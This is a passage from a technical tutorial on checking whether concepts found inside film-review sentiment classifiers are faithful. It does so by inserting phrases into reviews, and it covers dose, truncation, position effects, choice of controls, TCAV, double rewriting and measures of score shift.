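Readers can also predict whether each set of phrases will raise or lower the score, as long as they write down their predictions before anyone runs the test. Predictions written in advance would have settled the doubt about concept 3.

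Finally, a reader can test a proposed name by writing new examples. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that displays the snippets that activate a direction and lets users check whether their own text activates it too. Someone who thinks concept 3 represents mild approval could enter "quite a pleasant way to spend an evening", and then a neutral plot summary. If only the plot summary activates the concept, "mild approval" is the wrong name.

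## Putting the phrases into the text

Yeh and colleagues appended five phrases to the end of every review and report no results for any other number or position. The size of a shift depends on the number and position of the phrases, what separates them, the length of the review, and whether the added words reach the classifier.

### Dose and dilution

A teaching example shows why the same phrases can have different effects on short and long reviews. Imagine a classifier that assigns every window a number for its evidence, positive for praise and negative for complaint, and then averages the numbers. The average is the logit of the prediction score s, defined as log(s/(1 − s)), so a logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5. If a review has T windows with mean evidence r, and the experimenter adds k windows with mean evidence p, the logit changes by

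$$\frac{Tr+kp}{T+k}-r=\frac{k}{T+k}\,(p-r)$$

The fraction k/(T + k) is the added text's share of the lengthened review, so the same phrases affect a short review more than a long one. A review with 23 windows and mean evidence of +1 has a score of 0.73. Adding five phrases with mean evidence of −6 changes the logit by 5/28 × (−7) = −1.25, which lowers the score to 0.44 and changes the predicted class. In a review with 95 windows and the same initial mean evidence, these phrases change the logit by only 5/100 × (−7) = −0.35, so the score falls to 0.66 and the class stays the same.

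Another classifier might set its logit to the value of the strongest window, meaning the one farthest from zero. If the strongest window in the review has a value of +1, inserting a single phrase with a value of −6 changes the logit to −6, whether the review is short or long. Length still matters a little, because a long review is more likely to contain a window stronger than the phrase.

| Phrases added | Score, averaging, 23 windows | Score, averaging, 95 windows | Score, strongest evidence only |
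|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

Real classifiers may not match either column, but testing several doses gives some idea of how they combine evidence. But the dose curve alone can mislead because real phrases vary in strength. The word "worst" would appear in about 34% of single draws from concept 1's pool and about 87% of draws of five. A classifier that responded fully to one "worst" and ignored the rest would therefore still show a mean shift that grew with the dose. Comparing short and long reviews at the same dose is a better way to detect dilution.

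Dilution affects the control too. Adding neutral sentences with evidence of 0 would lower the logit of the 23-window review by 0.18, because its praise would make up a smaller share of the text. The same sentences would raise the logit of an equally negative review by the same amount, so a control's mean shift can be near zero even when it changes the logits of most reviews. If the control adds the same number of windows, with mean evidence q, subtracting its effect leaves k/(T + k) × (p − q), which still depends on the review's length but not on its own evidence r.

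These calculations are a reason to insert phrases into both positive and negative reviews and report the two groups separately. Inserted criticism can lower a score of 0.95 much further than a score of 0.02, which can fall by at most 0.02, so using only positive reviews would make a negative concept look more powerful. Reporting results by review length would also show whether a small average shift comes from weak phrases or from long reviews.

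Inserting more phrases isn't necessarily better. Twenty phrases added to a 23-window review would make up 47% of the text, and few real reviews are nearly half fragments. One or two phrases keep the text closer to what the classifier normally processes, but their effect may be too small to distinguish from noise.

### Joining the phrases

Joining phrases creates text that the concept search never ranked. If windows are ten words long and advance one word at a time, appending five ten-word phrases to a review creates 50 new windows. Five of these are the retrieved phrases, and the other 45 straddle a join between the review and the first phrase or between two phrases. Some of these 45 will resemble the concept because they contain most of a retrieved phrase, but others will be half one fragment and half another.

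A full stop after the review and after each phrase makes a fragment less likely to attach to the sentence before it, but windows can still straddle the join. The experimenter should therefore run the lengthened review through the lower part of the classifier and recompute the concept scores. If the intended concept's score hasn't risen, the insertion failed before the classifier used the concept. This check is even more useful for a transformer, where the activations at the inserted words can depend on the whole review.

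Introductory words are also risky. For example, "Other viewers wrote:" would make the fragments grammatical, but it would attribute them to someone other than the reviewer, and a good sentiment classifier should give other people's opinions less weight.

### When the added words never arrive

Many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and truncate longer texts. Truncation may cut off the appended phrases, which leaves the shift at zero whether or not the concept affects the classifier. It may also remove original words to make room for the phrases.

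The problem affects a sizeable minority of film reviews. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, found that IMDb reviews averaged 292 tokens and that 12.69% of them exceeded BERT's limit of 512. If those reviews showed a false shift of zero and the rest had a mean shift of −0.40, the overall mean would be −0.35. Reviews just under the limit would lose part of the added text. BERT reserves two tokens for special markers, so a 480-token review leaves room for only 30 more.

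Sun, Qiu and colleagues compared three ways to shorten long reviews. Keeping the first 510 tokens gave a test error of 5.63%, keeping the last 510 gave 5.44%, and keeping the first 128 and last 382 gave 5.42%. The first two differ by about 48 of the 25,000 test reviews, so it would be hard to tell from a classifier's accuracy which rule it uses. In an insertion test, though, the rule determines what happens when phrases are appended to an overlong review. The first rule cuts the phrases off, while under the second they displace words from the review's opening, and under the third, words from its middle.

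Losing original text can itself affect the classifier. *DocBERT* (2019) reports that cutting IMDB reviews to 256 tokens reduced BERT's accuracy below that of a much smaller, older type of network. A control of the same length would displace the same words, so subtracting its effect removes much of this problem. But the result would describe reviews that lack their openings or middles.

A cleaner approach is to shorten every review in advance to leave room for the largest dose, and to use the shortened review's score as the starting point. Every comparison then involves the same original words. However, the starting scores for long reviews may differ from those the classifier would give in ordinary use.

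Some classifiers avoid truncation by dividing a long text into chunks and combining the results. Sun, Qiu and colleagues tried combining them by averaging, by taking the maximum, and with learned weights. Averaging can give the same insertion more weight in one review than in another. Suppose each chunk holds 510 tokens and the chunks fill in order. Adding 60 tokens to a 500-token review puts 50 of them into a second chunk, which counts as much as the first. A 440-token review still fits in one chunk after the same addition, so the added tokens get no extra weight.

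### Start or end

Transformers can give different weight to the same words in different places. In most language models that generate text, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this mathematically and finds that, over many layers, causal masking favours the earliest tokens because their information passes through all the later ones. Some methods of encoding position have the opposite tendency because they weaken the connection between tokens that are farther apart.

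In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) use these competing tendencies to derive a profile of influence that is often U-shaped, with the most influence at the start and end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between their calculation and the measured influence of input tokens was about 85% lower than for two simpler versions. The profile is not universal. In a memory task in *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a network that processed lists in order favoured the first items, but T5, whose encoder can use context in both directions, did not.

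Encoders, which turn a text into vectors rather than continuing it, are closer to ordinary sentiment classifiers. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) added meaningless placeholder text to documents and measured how much each document's embedding, a single vector for the whole text, changed. When the addition was about a fifth of the text, the similarity between old and new embeddings was 0.885 after insertion at the start and 0.963 after insertion at the end, for models that assign a fixed vector to each position. The figures were 0.819 and 0.968 for models that encode position by rotating vectors, and 0.981 and 0.999 for models that penalise distance directly. Larger additions had larger effects wherever they were inserted.

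Openings often summarise a text, so an encoder might reasonably give them more weight. To test this, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, and earlier ones still received more weight. They suspect the cause is truncation during training, which removes the ends of long texts and so gives the model less training on late positions. They measured changes in embeddings, not sentiment scores, and training a classifier on top could alter those changes. Still, a test that only appends phrases may put them where an encoder responds least.

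The evidence on language models that classify from instructions is more mixed. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models large sets of short texts and asked which of two labels was more common. Sentiment was one of five tasks. With 2,000 texts, 55% of them in the majority, reordering the texts changed each model's accuracy by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders, and by about 90 for some models. Models generally did best when the majority texts came first. This advantage persisted with only 100 texts, and changing the prompt gave no consistent improvement.

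In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), by contrast, models rated descriptions of job candidates one at a time, and later words mattered more. When two orders of the same traits received different ratings, every model more often favoured the version with the positive traits last. This task is closer to scoring one film review than counting labels across 2,000 texts would be, but a list of adjectives still differs from a review. There is no safe general rule about whether a phrase has more effect at the start or the end of a text, so the experimenter should test both.

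The control needs to be in the same position as the phrases, but this doesn't remove the effect of position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the weight of each position was almost the same for eight natural texts and a scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. If a position multiplies the influence of whatever is there by w, subtracting the control leaves w(p − q), where p and q are the unweighted influences of the phrase and the control. A small w would make even a strongly negative concept look weak.

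### Models that follow instructions

A trained classifier scores everything it receives as text. An instruction-following model's prompt contains both the task and the review, so the model may process appended phrases as part of the review, a second review, or a comment from the user. Placing the review and the phrases together inside clear markers reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. None of the nine models in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data, and prompt changes and further training either failed to separate the two reliably or made the models less useful.

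The model may also fail to return a label. According to *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), models given minimal prompts for sentiment often went on describing the film. A broken fragment just before the answer might encourage this. The experimenter can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted labels instead of letting it write freely.

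Even a valid answer may move in a direction that the phrase's wording doesn't suggest. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after a review that had no bearing on those requirements. Praise for the inferior product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism raised that probability by 17.1 points. Mentioning the product mattered far more than the review's opinion of it. A negative phrase should matter more in sentiment scoring, which is a different task, but the result is a reason not to assume that any shift comes from the phrase's sentiment.

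Telling the model to be careful changes the test without fully solving the problem. In a separate set of decisions, Zheng and colleagues found that a reminder to evaluate the material critically reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37%, but slightly increased the effect of positive ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, added descriptions of the desired behaviour to prompts for sentiment analysis and three other tasks. On average, the descriptions helped the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. An insertion test on a prompted model therefore tests the model together with its prompt. The experimenter should keep the prompt fixed and publish it, including whether the question comes before or after the review, since that determines what text separates the added phrases from the answer.

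### Relation to CheckList

Researchers were already adding phrases to inputs to test sentiment software before this experiment used the technique to check discovered concepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for finding errors in language software through small, targeted tests. One test added phrases such as "You are extraordinary" or "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, and the classifier failed if its sentiment score moved in the wrong direction by more than 0.1. Another added random web links or user names, which should make no difference, and the classifier failed if its predicted class changed and its probability changed by more than 0.1.

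| Classifier, tested in 2019 | Failures, positive phrase | Failures, negative phrase | Failures, random link or name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.6% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Google | 12.4% | 34.6% | 13.4% |
| Amazon | 1.4% | 5.0% | 24.8% |
| BERT | 0.2% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| RoBERTa | 10.2% | 13.2% | 7.4% |

These are old systems, and a tweet is much shorter than a film review. The failure rates still show that plain insults can raise the score of many individual texts. A mean alone would hide such cases, so an insertion test should also count the reviews whose scores move in the wrong direction.

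CheckList tests whether a classifier behaves correctly, whereas the insertion test checks whether an explanation of the classifier is correct. If an insult raises the score, Ribeiro and colleagues count it as an error in the classifier. In an insertion test, the same result would count against an explanation that the classifier treats insults as negative evidence. An explanation that predicted the rise would pass, even though the classifier's behaviour is wrong. Likewise, if a concept consisted of web links and the classifier responded to them, the insertion test could support the explanation while CheckList exposed a fault.

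A lack of change also means different things in the two tests. A classifier that ignores the added phrases passes CheckList's directional test, because its score hasn't moved the wrong way. In an insertion test, if the added phrases change the score no more than the control does, that is evidence against the claim that the concept drives the score.

### A recommended default

For a classifier of film reviews, a sensible default is to add one, two and five phrases, testing each number at the start of the review and again at the end. The experimenter draws five phrases for each review, then adds the first alone, the first two, or all five. Both positions use the same phrases, so a difference in results between them can't come from a different draw. The controls follow the same plan, with a full stop at every join.

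Before scoring, the experimenter shortens any review that wouldn't leave room for the largest dose. After the software tokenizes and truncates the lengthened text, a simple program should check that every added token remains and that the original tokens are unchanged from the starting version. With 12,500 reviews, four concepts and one control, the full plan requires 387,500 scores, including those for the starting versions. A small network can produce these with little computation, and for a large language model a random sample of reviews would be enough. If a concept raises the score at one end of the review and lowers it at the other, the experimenter should report both results instead of averaging them.

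## Choosing the controls

The experimenter inserts a control, which is text that shares some properties with the retrieved phrases, and subtracts its effect to remove the contribution of those properties. The more properties the control shares with the phrases, the fewer rival explanations remain for the control-adjusted shift. Random words are a weak control because they have little in common with the phrases except their number. A stronger control is a set of equally harsh phrases on another subject, which share almost everything with the retrieved phrases except the concept.

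### Random words, sentences and windows

The loosest control adds as many random words as the retrieved phrases contain. It shows whether the classifier reacts to any extra text of that length in that position. Sampling uniformly from the vocabulary gives mostly rare words, while sampling by frequency gives a jumble of common ones. Both are less like normal English than a phrase fragment, so they may disturb the classifier more than the retrieved phrases do. If nonsense text alone lowered the mean score by 0.10, subtracting its effect would make a negative concept look 0.10 weaker than it is and a positive one 0.10 stronger.

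A useful variation is to shuffle the words of the retrieved phrases, so that the classifier receives the same words in a meaningless order. If the shift stays the same, the phrases matter only as a bag of words, and a short word list might explain the classifier as well as the concept does. This is plausible for concept 1 in the 2020 experiment, because "worst" appears often in its windows.

Random sentences are readable, so they show whether adding ordinary prose to a review changes the score. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, they barely changed it, leaving the mean at 0.498. But whole sentences are better formed than the retrieved phrases and may also be longer.

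Random windows remove those differences. The experimenter cuts them from the same texts as the retrieved phrases, with the same number of words, and joins them to the review in the same way. If the phrases come from training reviews, the random windows should too, so that the classifier has been trained on both. The experimenter doesn't need to exclude the concept's own pool, because 37,500 reviews contain millions of windows when each starts one word after the last, and a random draw will almost never include one of the nearest 500.

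The phrases still differ in content. Many windows in a film review describe the plot or name an actor and carry little opinion, while windows near a concept such as blunt criticism carry a lot. The two sets therefore differ in how strongly they are worded as well as in how well they match the concept, and either difference could cause the shift.

### Equally harsh phrases about something else

Suppose a search returns a vector whose nearest phrases all complain about the acting, and a reader names the vector "bad acting". The scores in this table are invented.

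| Text added to every review | Mean prediction score (invented) | Control-adjusted shift for "bad acting" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | |
| Phrases for "bad acting" | 0.30 | |
| Random sentences | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Equally harsh phrases about the script, the sound or the ticket price | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The concept looks like a clear success when compared with random sentences, but it has almost no effect of its own when compared with equally harsh phrases. A classifier that reacted to harsh words whatever their subject would produce scores like these. Random sentences control for the insertion itself, and equally harsh phrases also control for harsh wording. If the equally harsh phrases had left the mean at 0.43, the remaining change of −0.13 would be evidence that complaints about acting have an extra effect.

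The 2020 results don't show whether the classifier distinguishes direct from indirect criticism. Concept 1, blunt criticism, lowered the mean score much further than concept 2, indirect criticism, but "worst" and "awful" are also stronger words than "not" and "too", so the classifier may simply respond more to stronger language.

To build this control, the experimenter collects candidate windows whose inner product with the concept vector is low, for example below the threshold β, under which the discovery method sets a match to zero. People who don't know which windows belong to the concept then rate how positive or negative the candidates and the retrieved phrases are. The experimenter pairs each retrieved phrase with a candidate of similar rating and length, and checks that the ratings in the two sets have the same average and a similar spread.

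A word list can replace some of the human rating. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) built short phrases from a lexicon that rates each word's emotional intensity, dropping every word rated below 0.5. A lexicon takes little effort to use and its ratings are repeatable, but it rates "awful" the same even in "not awful", so someone still needs to read the results.

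The ratings used to match controls should not come from the classifier under test. If the effects of added windows are roughly additive, two sets of windows with the same classifier scores will shift a review's score by about the same amount, whatever their concepts. Matching on those scores would therefore push the adjusted shift towards zero, and every concept would fail the test.

Even a well-matched control leaves other possible explanations, because matching phrases on one property doesn't match them on all the others. For example, complaints about acting may mention actors' names more often than other complaints do, and the classifier may have learned that certain names appear in bad reviews. It therefore helps to inspect the words that differ most in frequency between the two sets.

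### Phrases from a random direction

A random direction provides a check on the retrieval procedure. The experimenter draws one number from a normal distribution for each dimension of the activation space, scales the resulting vector to length one, and retrieves its nearest windows in the same way as for a concept. The retrieved phrases can look convincing, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed for BERT, but phrases that look convincing may not affect a model's output. Li and colleagues compared measures of readability with measures of faithfulness for 200 neurons and sparse-autoencoder directions in a small language model, and found correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3.

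The experimenter should compare the size of the concept's shift, ignoring its sign, with the sizes of the shifts from several random directions. Averaging the random shifts is a mistake because some directions will retrieve praise and others complaint, so even large shifts can cancel out. If the concept were no better than a random direction, its chance of having the largest shift among itself and N random directions would be 1/(N + 1). That is 50% with one random direction and 5% with 19. Testing four concepts while keeping the overall risk of a false success at 5% requires 79 random directions, which takes 79,000 scores on a sample of 1,000 reviews.

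How hard this control is to beat depends on the layer. Suppose variation in sentiment lies along one direction of a d-dimensional activation space and has variance V_s, while everything else has a total variance of V_o, spread evenly over the other d − 1 dimensions. The squared cosine between a random direction and the sentiment direction is 1/d on average. For a random direction with exactly that value, the share of its variance due to sentiment is

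$$\frac{V_s/d}{V_s/d+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{d}\right)V_o/(d-1)}=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_o}$$

Sentiment makes up the same share of the variance along a typical random direction as it does in the whole layer. If that share is half in a late layer, the windows at the far end of a random direction will often be strong praise or strong complaint. Inserting them may then shift the classifier's output as much as inserting phrases from the discovered concepts. Random directions should have much less effect in an early layer, where sentiment is a small part of the variance.

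A concept that fails this control may still affect the classifier, but no more than an arbitrary direction does, so the shift is no reason to trust the search. A concept that passes may have an unfair advantage, because the method of Yeh and colleagues rewards vectors that lie close to many windows, and a random vector may lie close to none. A stricter control uses the activation of a randomly chosen window as the vector, which guarantees at least one close match and usually gives several.

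### Random concepts in TCAV

Comparing against random concepts predates the insertion test. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that a person defines with examples. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and the concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between them.

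The next step is to find out whether a tiny move along v would raise the network's output for "zebra". For a picture x with activations f(x), the rate of change is

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where h computes the logit for "zebra" from the activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Unlike the insertion test, this changes no input, so it avoids broken text. But it only describes the effect of a very small change in the activations.

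Kim and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen pictures yield a vector with a score. To guard against this, they retrain the concept vector many times, typically 500, against a different set of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect for a meaningless concept. They set a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. A concept whose score depends heavily on which random pictures were used should fail.

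The assumption that random concepts score 0.5 on average doesn't always hold for text. Nejadgholi and colleagues applied TCAV to three classifiers of abusive language, named after their training data, and built random concepts from random tweets. These concepts averaged a score of 0.5 for the Civil Comments classifier but 0.7 for the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for all three. With 500 runs, an average of 0.7 would be about 11 standard errors above 0.5, so a meaningless concept would count as significant. They avoided this by comparing each concept's scores with the measured scores of random concepts.

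They also separated the direction of an effect from its size. The concept they tested was describing a protected group with words for negative emotions. For Jigsaw, moving towards this concept raised the abuse score for every input, compared with 70% of inputs for random concepts, but the average effect was 0.04, no larger than the 0.05 for random concepts. For TweetEval, the direction was just as consistent, but the size was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. The Jigsaw result shows that a concept can change scores in a consistent direction without having a larger effect than a random concept.

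A comparison with random concepts can't show whether an effect is specific to the concept being tested. In a second experiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately, using phrases of the form "They are" followed by an emotion word. On TweetEval, all four had a perfect direction score and a significantly larger effect than random concepts. Someone who tested only sadness could have concluded that the classifier associates sadness with abuse. The effect sizes were 0.20 for disgust, 0.17 for anger, 0.13 for fear and 0.11 for sadness, so much of sadness's effect may come from something all negative emotions share. The phrases weren't matched for intensity, which could account for some of the differences.

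TCAV's relative concept vectors are similar to the comparison with related phrases, because they use other concepts instead of random pictures. To isolate stripes, for instance, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. The resulting vector should contain less of what all textures have in common.

### Random concepts as a test of the measurement

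Random concepts can also reveal a fault in a measure of faithfulness. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) started from the requirement that a random explanation should score worse than a good one. They built an explanation of an image classifier from the weights of its final layer, which is as faithful as an explanation can be. They then replaced the importance of each concept with random values, and after that made the concept vectors random as well.

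Each measure Kumar and Ahuja tested uses a surrogate, a model designed to reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation. In the completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues, the surrogate includes a small network with about a million trained parameters. ICE, another method for images, rebuilds the activations without extra training. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate predicted the same class as the classifier.

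| Surrogate | Classifier's own weights | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, Yeh and colleagues | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, Kumar and Ahuja | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The completeness measure gave the fully random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. ICE detected random vectors but not random importances, because its surrogate doesn't use importances. SURF's agreement fell only slightly when the importances were random, but SURF also compares the probabilities for all classes. The error in that comparison, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883.

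The 9.0% is suspicious because the surrogate received the same directions the classifier uses. The network probably failed to train properly, and a version trained with a different objective stayed near 6% in all three cases. The result shows that a trained surrogate can give a high score to a meaningless explanation, though it doesn't prove that completeness systematically favours random concepts. A completeness of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

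Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same image classifier. The concepts from the 2020 method had an error of 0.882, almost the same as the fully random explanation. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. The test is harsh on the 2020 method because SURF uses its ConceptSHAP values as weights in a sum, whereas Yeh and colleagues designed them as shares of accuracy. SURF also applies only to a network's final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja tested it only on images, so the result doesn't show how good the four film-review concepts are.

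An experimenter can check an insertion test the same way, by rerunning the whole procedure, including the matching and the statistics, with random directions in place of the concepts. If the random directions succeed about as often as the concepts did, the procedure is faulty.

### Windows chosen by their score

The last control selects windows by their effect on the classifier rather than by concept. The experimenter runs each window by itself through the classifier, takes the 500 with the most extreme scores in the same direction as the concept, and inserts five at a time. A short window is an unusual input for a classifier trained on whole reviews, so it is better to insert a few thousand candidates into real reviews and keep those with the largest average effect. These reviews should be separate from the ones in the final test, because otherwise some windows will be selected by chance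 and the control will look stronger than it is.

This gives an estimate of how far five fragments can move the score. Suppose the most negative windows lower the mean from 0.52 to 0.10, again an invented figure. The "bad acting" phrases, which lowered it to 0.30, then have about half that effect. Few concepts will beat windows chosen for their effect, so falling short of them shouldn't count against a concept.

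Comparing the two lists of windows is more informative. If the concept's 500 nearest windows are mostly the same as the 500 lowest-scoring ones, the concept may represent little more than the classifier's output. This can easily happen near the end of a network. Where the upper part h computes the logit as a weighted sum of the activations, the lowest-scoring windows are those whose activations point most nearly opposite to the weights. A concept vector that also points opposite to the weights will retrieve these windows too. Inserting them then shows only that low-scoring windows lower the score, which is true regardless of the concept.

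If the lists differ but the shifts are similar, the concept corresponds to a separate group of influential phrases. This result supports the explanation better, but the concept's phrases still need to be compared with equally harsh ones.

### Rewriting twice

Fragments read awkwardly when added to a review, so an experimenter may prefer to have a language model work the criticism into the text. But a language model that rewrites a review tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a control for this problem in experiments on reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. The same control works for any model that turns text into a number.

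In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The reward model scored one original at −7.6 and its rewrite at −5.6. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. The researchers then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so the difference between their scores was zero, the correct estimate of the vowel's effect.

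For a review x that lacks a concept, the double comparison with a sentiment classifier is

$$\delta=s\big(\mathrm{Re}(x,1)\big)-s\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x,1),0)\big)$$

where s is the score, Re(x, 1) is the review after a rewrite that adds the concept, and the second rewrite takes the concept out again. The original review's score doesn't appear in the formula. Any side effect that is present in both versions cancels out.

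Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, asking whether longer reviews get higher scores. They selected samples of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, comparing long reviews with short ones made length appear to have a larger effect. The effect estimated by double rewriting stayed near zero. The single rewriting estimate was also near zero, but it fell further below zero as the correlation grew.

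They prove that the method gives the right average under two conditions: the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score adds to the concept's effect. The first condition fails if the language model lengthens a review when adding criticism but doesn't shorten it when removing criticism. Comparing the average length of the two versions would reveal this. The second condition is doubtful for prediction scores, which have a minimum and a maximum, so logits are safer here.

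Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, so cost is a minor concern. Discovered concepts are harder to handle because the search returns only a vector, and someone has to name the concept before a language model can be told to add it. If the name is wrong, the model will add the wrong thing. The experimenter should therefore check that the concept's score in the classifier rises after the first rewrite and falls after the second.

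### When matching removes the concept

One objection to strict matching is that the control can contain the concept being tested. If the concept is harsh criticism, a control made of equally harsh phrases contains it, because harshness is part of the concept. Subtracting that control would give a shift near zero even if the classifier relied on harsh criticism for every decision.

The objection is correct for a broad claim. If the claim is only that the classifier responds to harsh language, the control phrases should not be matched for harshness. They should keep the subject and change the strength, as in "the acting was a little flat" for "the acting was appalling". If the harsher phrases lower the score more, that supports the broad claim.

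Listing four separate concepts, however, implies the narrower claim that the classifier treats blunt and indirect criticism as different concepts rather than one concept at two strengths. For that claim, matching for strength removes only what the two concepts have in common. If nothing remains, the experimenter should merge them and give the result a broader name. Showing that a classifier uses "negative sentiment, weak to strong" is still a good finding, but less interesting than the original list suggested.

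The experimenter can also use control phrases that don't match the concept and range from mild to very harsh. For these and the concept's phrases, the experimenter plots the shift in the classifier's score against human ratings of harshness. If the concept's phrases lie on the controls' curve, their harshness is enough to explain their effect. If they lie well below it, they lower the score more than their harshness predicts, and the concept contributes something extra.

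This works only if the corpus contains harsh phrases that don't match the concept. For blunt criticism there may be almost none, because nearly every very harsh window could lie close to the vector. The experimenter would then have to match concept phrases with milder ones, and the adjusted shift would again include the effect of strength. No choice of windows from the corpus could separate the concept from its harshness, so the experimenter should report the number of acceptable matches and leave the narrower claim untested.

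## Measuring the shift and its uncertainty

An insertion test produces one prediction score for each original review and another for each set of phrases added to it. The 2020 experiment must have produced about 75,000 scores, which Yeh and colleagues reduced to six means. Other summaries keep more information.

### Five measures

Suppose the experimenter has K phrase sets for a concept, each with a few phrases to be inserted together, and adds each set to all N reviews. Let s_i be the prediction score of review i before insertion, s_ik its score with the concept's phrase set k, and t_ik its score with the control's phrase set k.

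$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean shift}&=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,k}\,(s_{ik}-s_i)\\
\text{control-adjusted shift}&=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,k}\,(s_{ik}-t_{ik})\\
\text{mean absolute shift}&=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,k}\,|s_{ik}-s_i|\\
\text{flip rate}&=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,k) \text{ in which the predicted class changes}}{NK}\\
\text{mean logit shift}&=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,k}\left[\log\frac{s_{ik}}{1-s_{ik}}-\log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}\right]
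\end{aligned}$$

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | Which way does the average score move, and how far? |
| Control-adjusted shift | How much of that depends on using the concept's phrases rather than the control's? |
| Mean absolute shift | How far do individual scores move, in either direction? |
| Flip rate | How often does the predicted class change? |
| Mean logit shift | How hard do the phrases push, wherever the score started? |

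Researchers used some of these measures to look for bias before anyone ran an insertion test on concepts. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial public figures and measured the mean shift in a toxicity model's score. On Reddit comments, some names raised the score by over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Within a single comment, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names averaged 0.107, about twice the gap between those averages, so a name's effect depended a good deal on the comment around it.

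### Opposite changes that cancel

On balanced data, the mean score can stay the same even when a control severely disrupts individual scores. For example, four reviews with scores of 0.98, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.02 have a mean of 0.5. A harmless control might change the scores to 0.97, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.03. A disruptive one might change them to 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, which nearly eliminates the difference between positive and negative reviews. The mean is still 0.5 in both cases.

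| Measure | Harmless control | Disruptive control |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0 | 0 |
| Mean logit shift | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% |
| Mean absolute shift | 0.01 | 0.425 |
| Slope of new scores against old | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The slope in the last row comes from fitting a straight line to the new scores against the old ones. It is 1 if the differences between reviews' scores stay the same and 0 if they disappear.

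A control mean near the baseline, like the 0.498 in the 2020 experiment, therefore can't show whether unusual input disturbs the classifier. A disturbance that pulls scores towards the middle wouldn't explain concept 1's mean of 0.103, which is close to 0, but it could partly explain concept 3's result. If concept 3's phrases had pulled every review to 0.594, the mean would have risen exactly as Yeh and colleagues report, even though a review that started at 0.98 would have dropped by almost 0.4.

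The mean shift and the mean absolute shift together show how much scores rose and how much they fell. If they are −0.10 and 0.20, falls contributed 0.15 and rises 0.05. An absolute shift can't be negative, so inserting even meaningless text will usually produce a positive mean absolute shift, and the concept's value should be reported beside the control's.

### Counting flips

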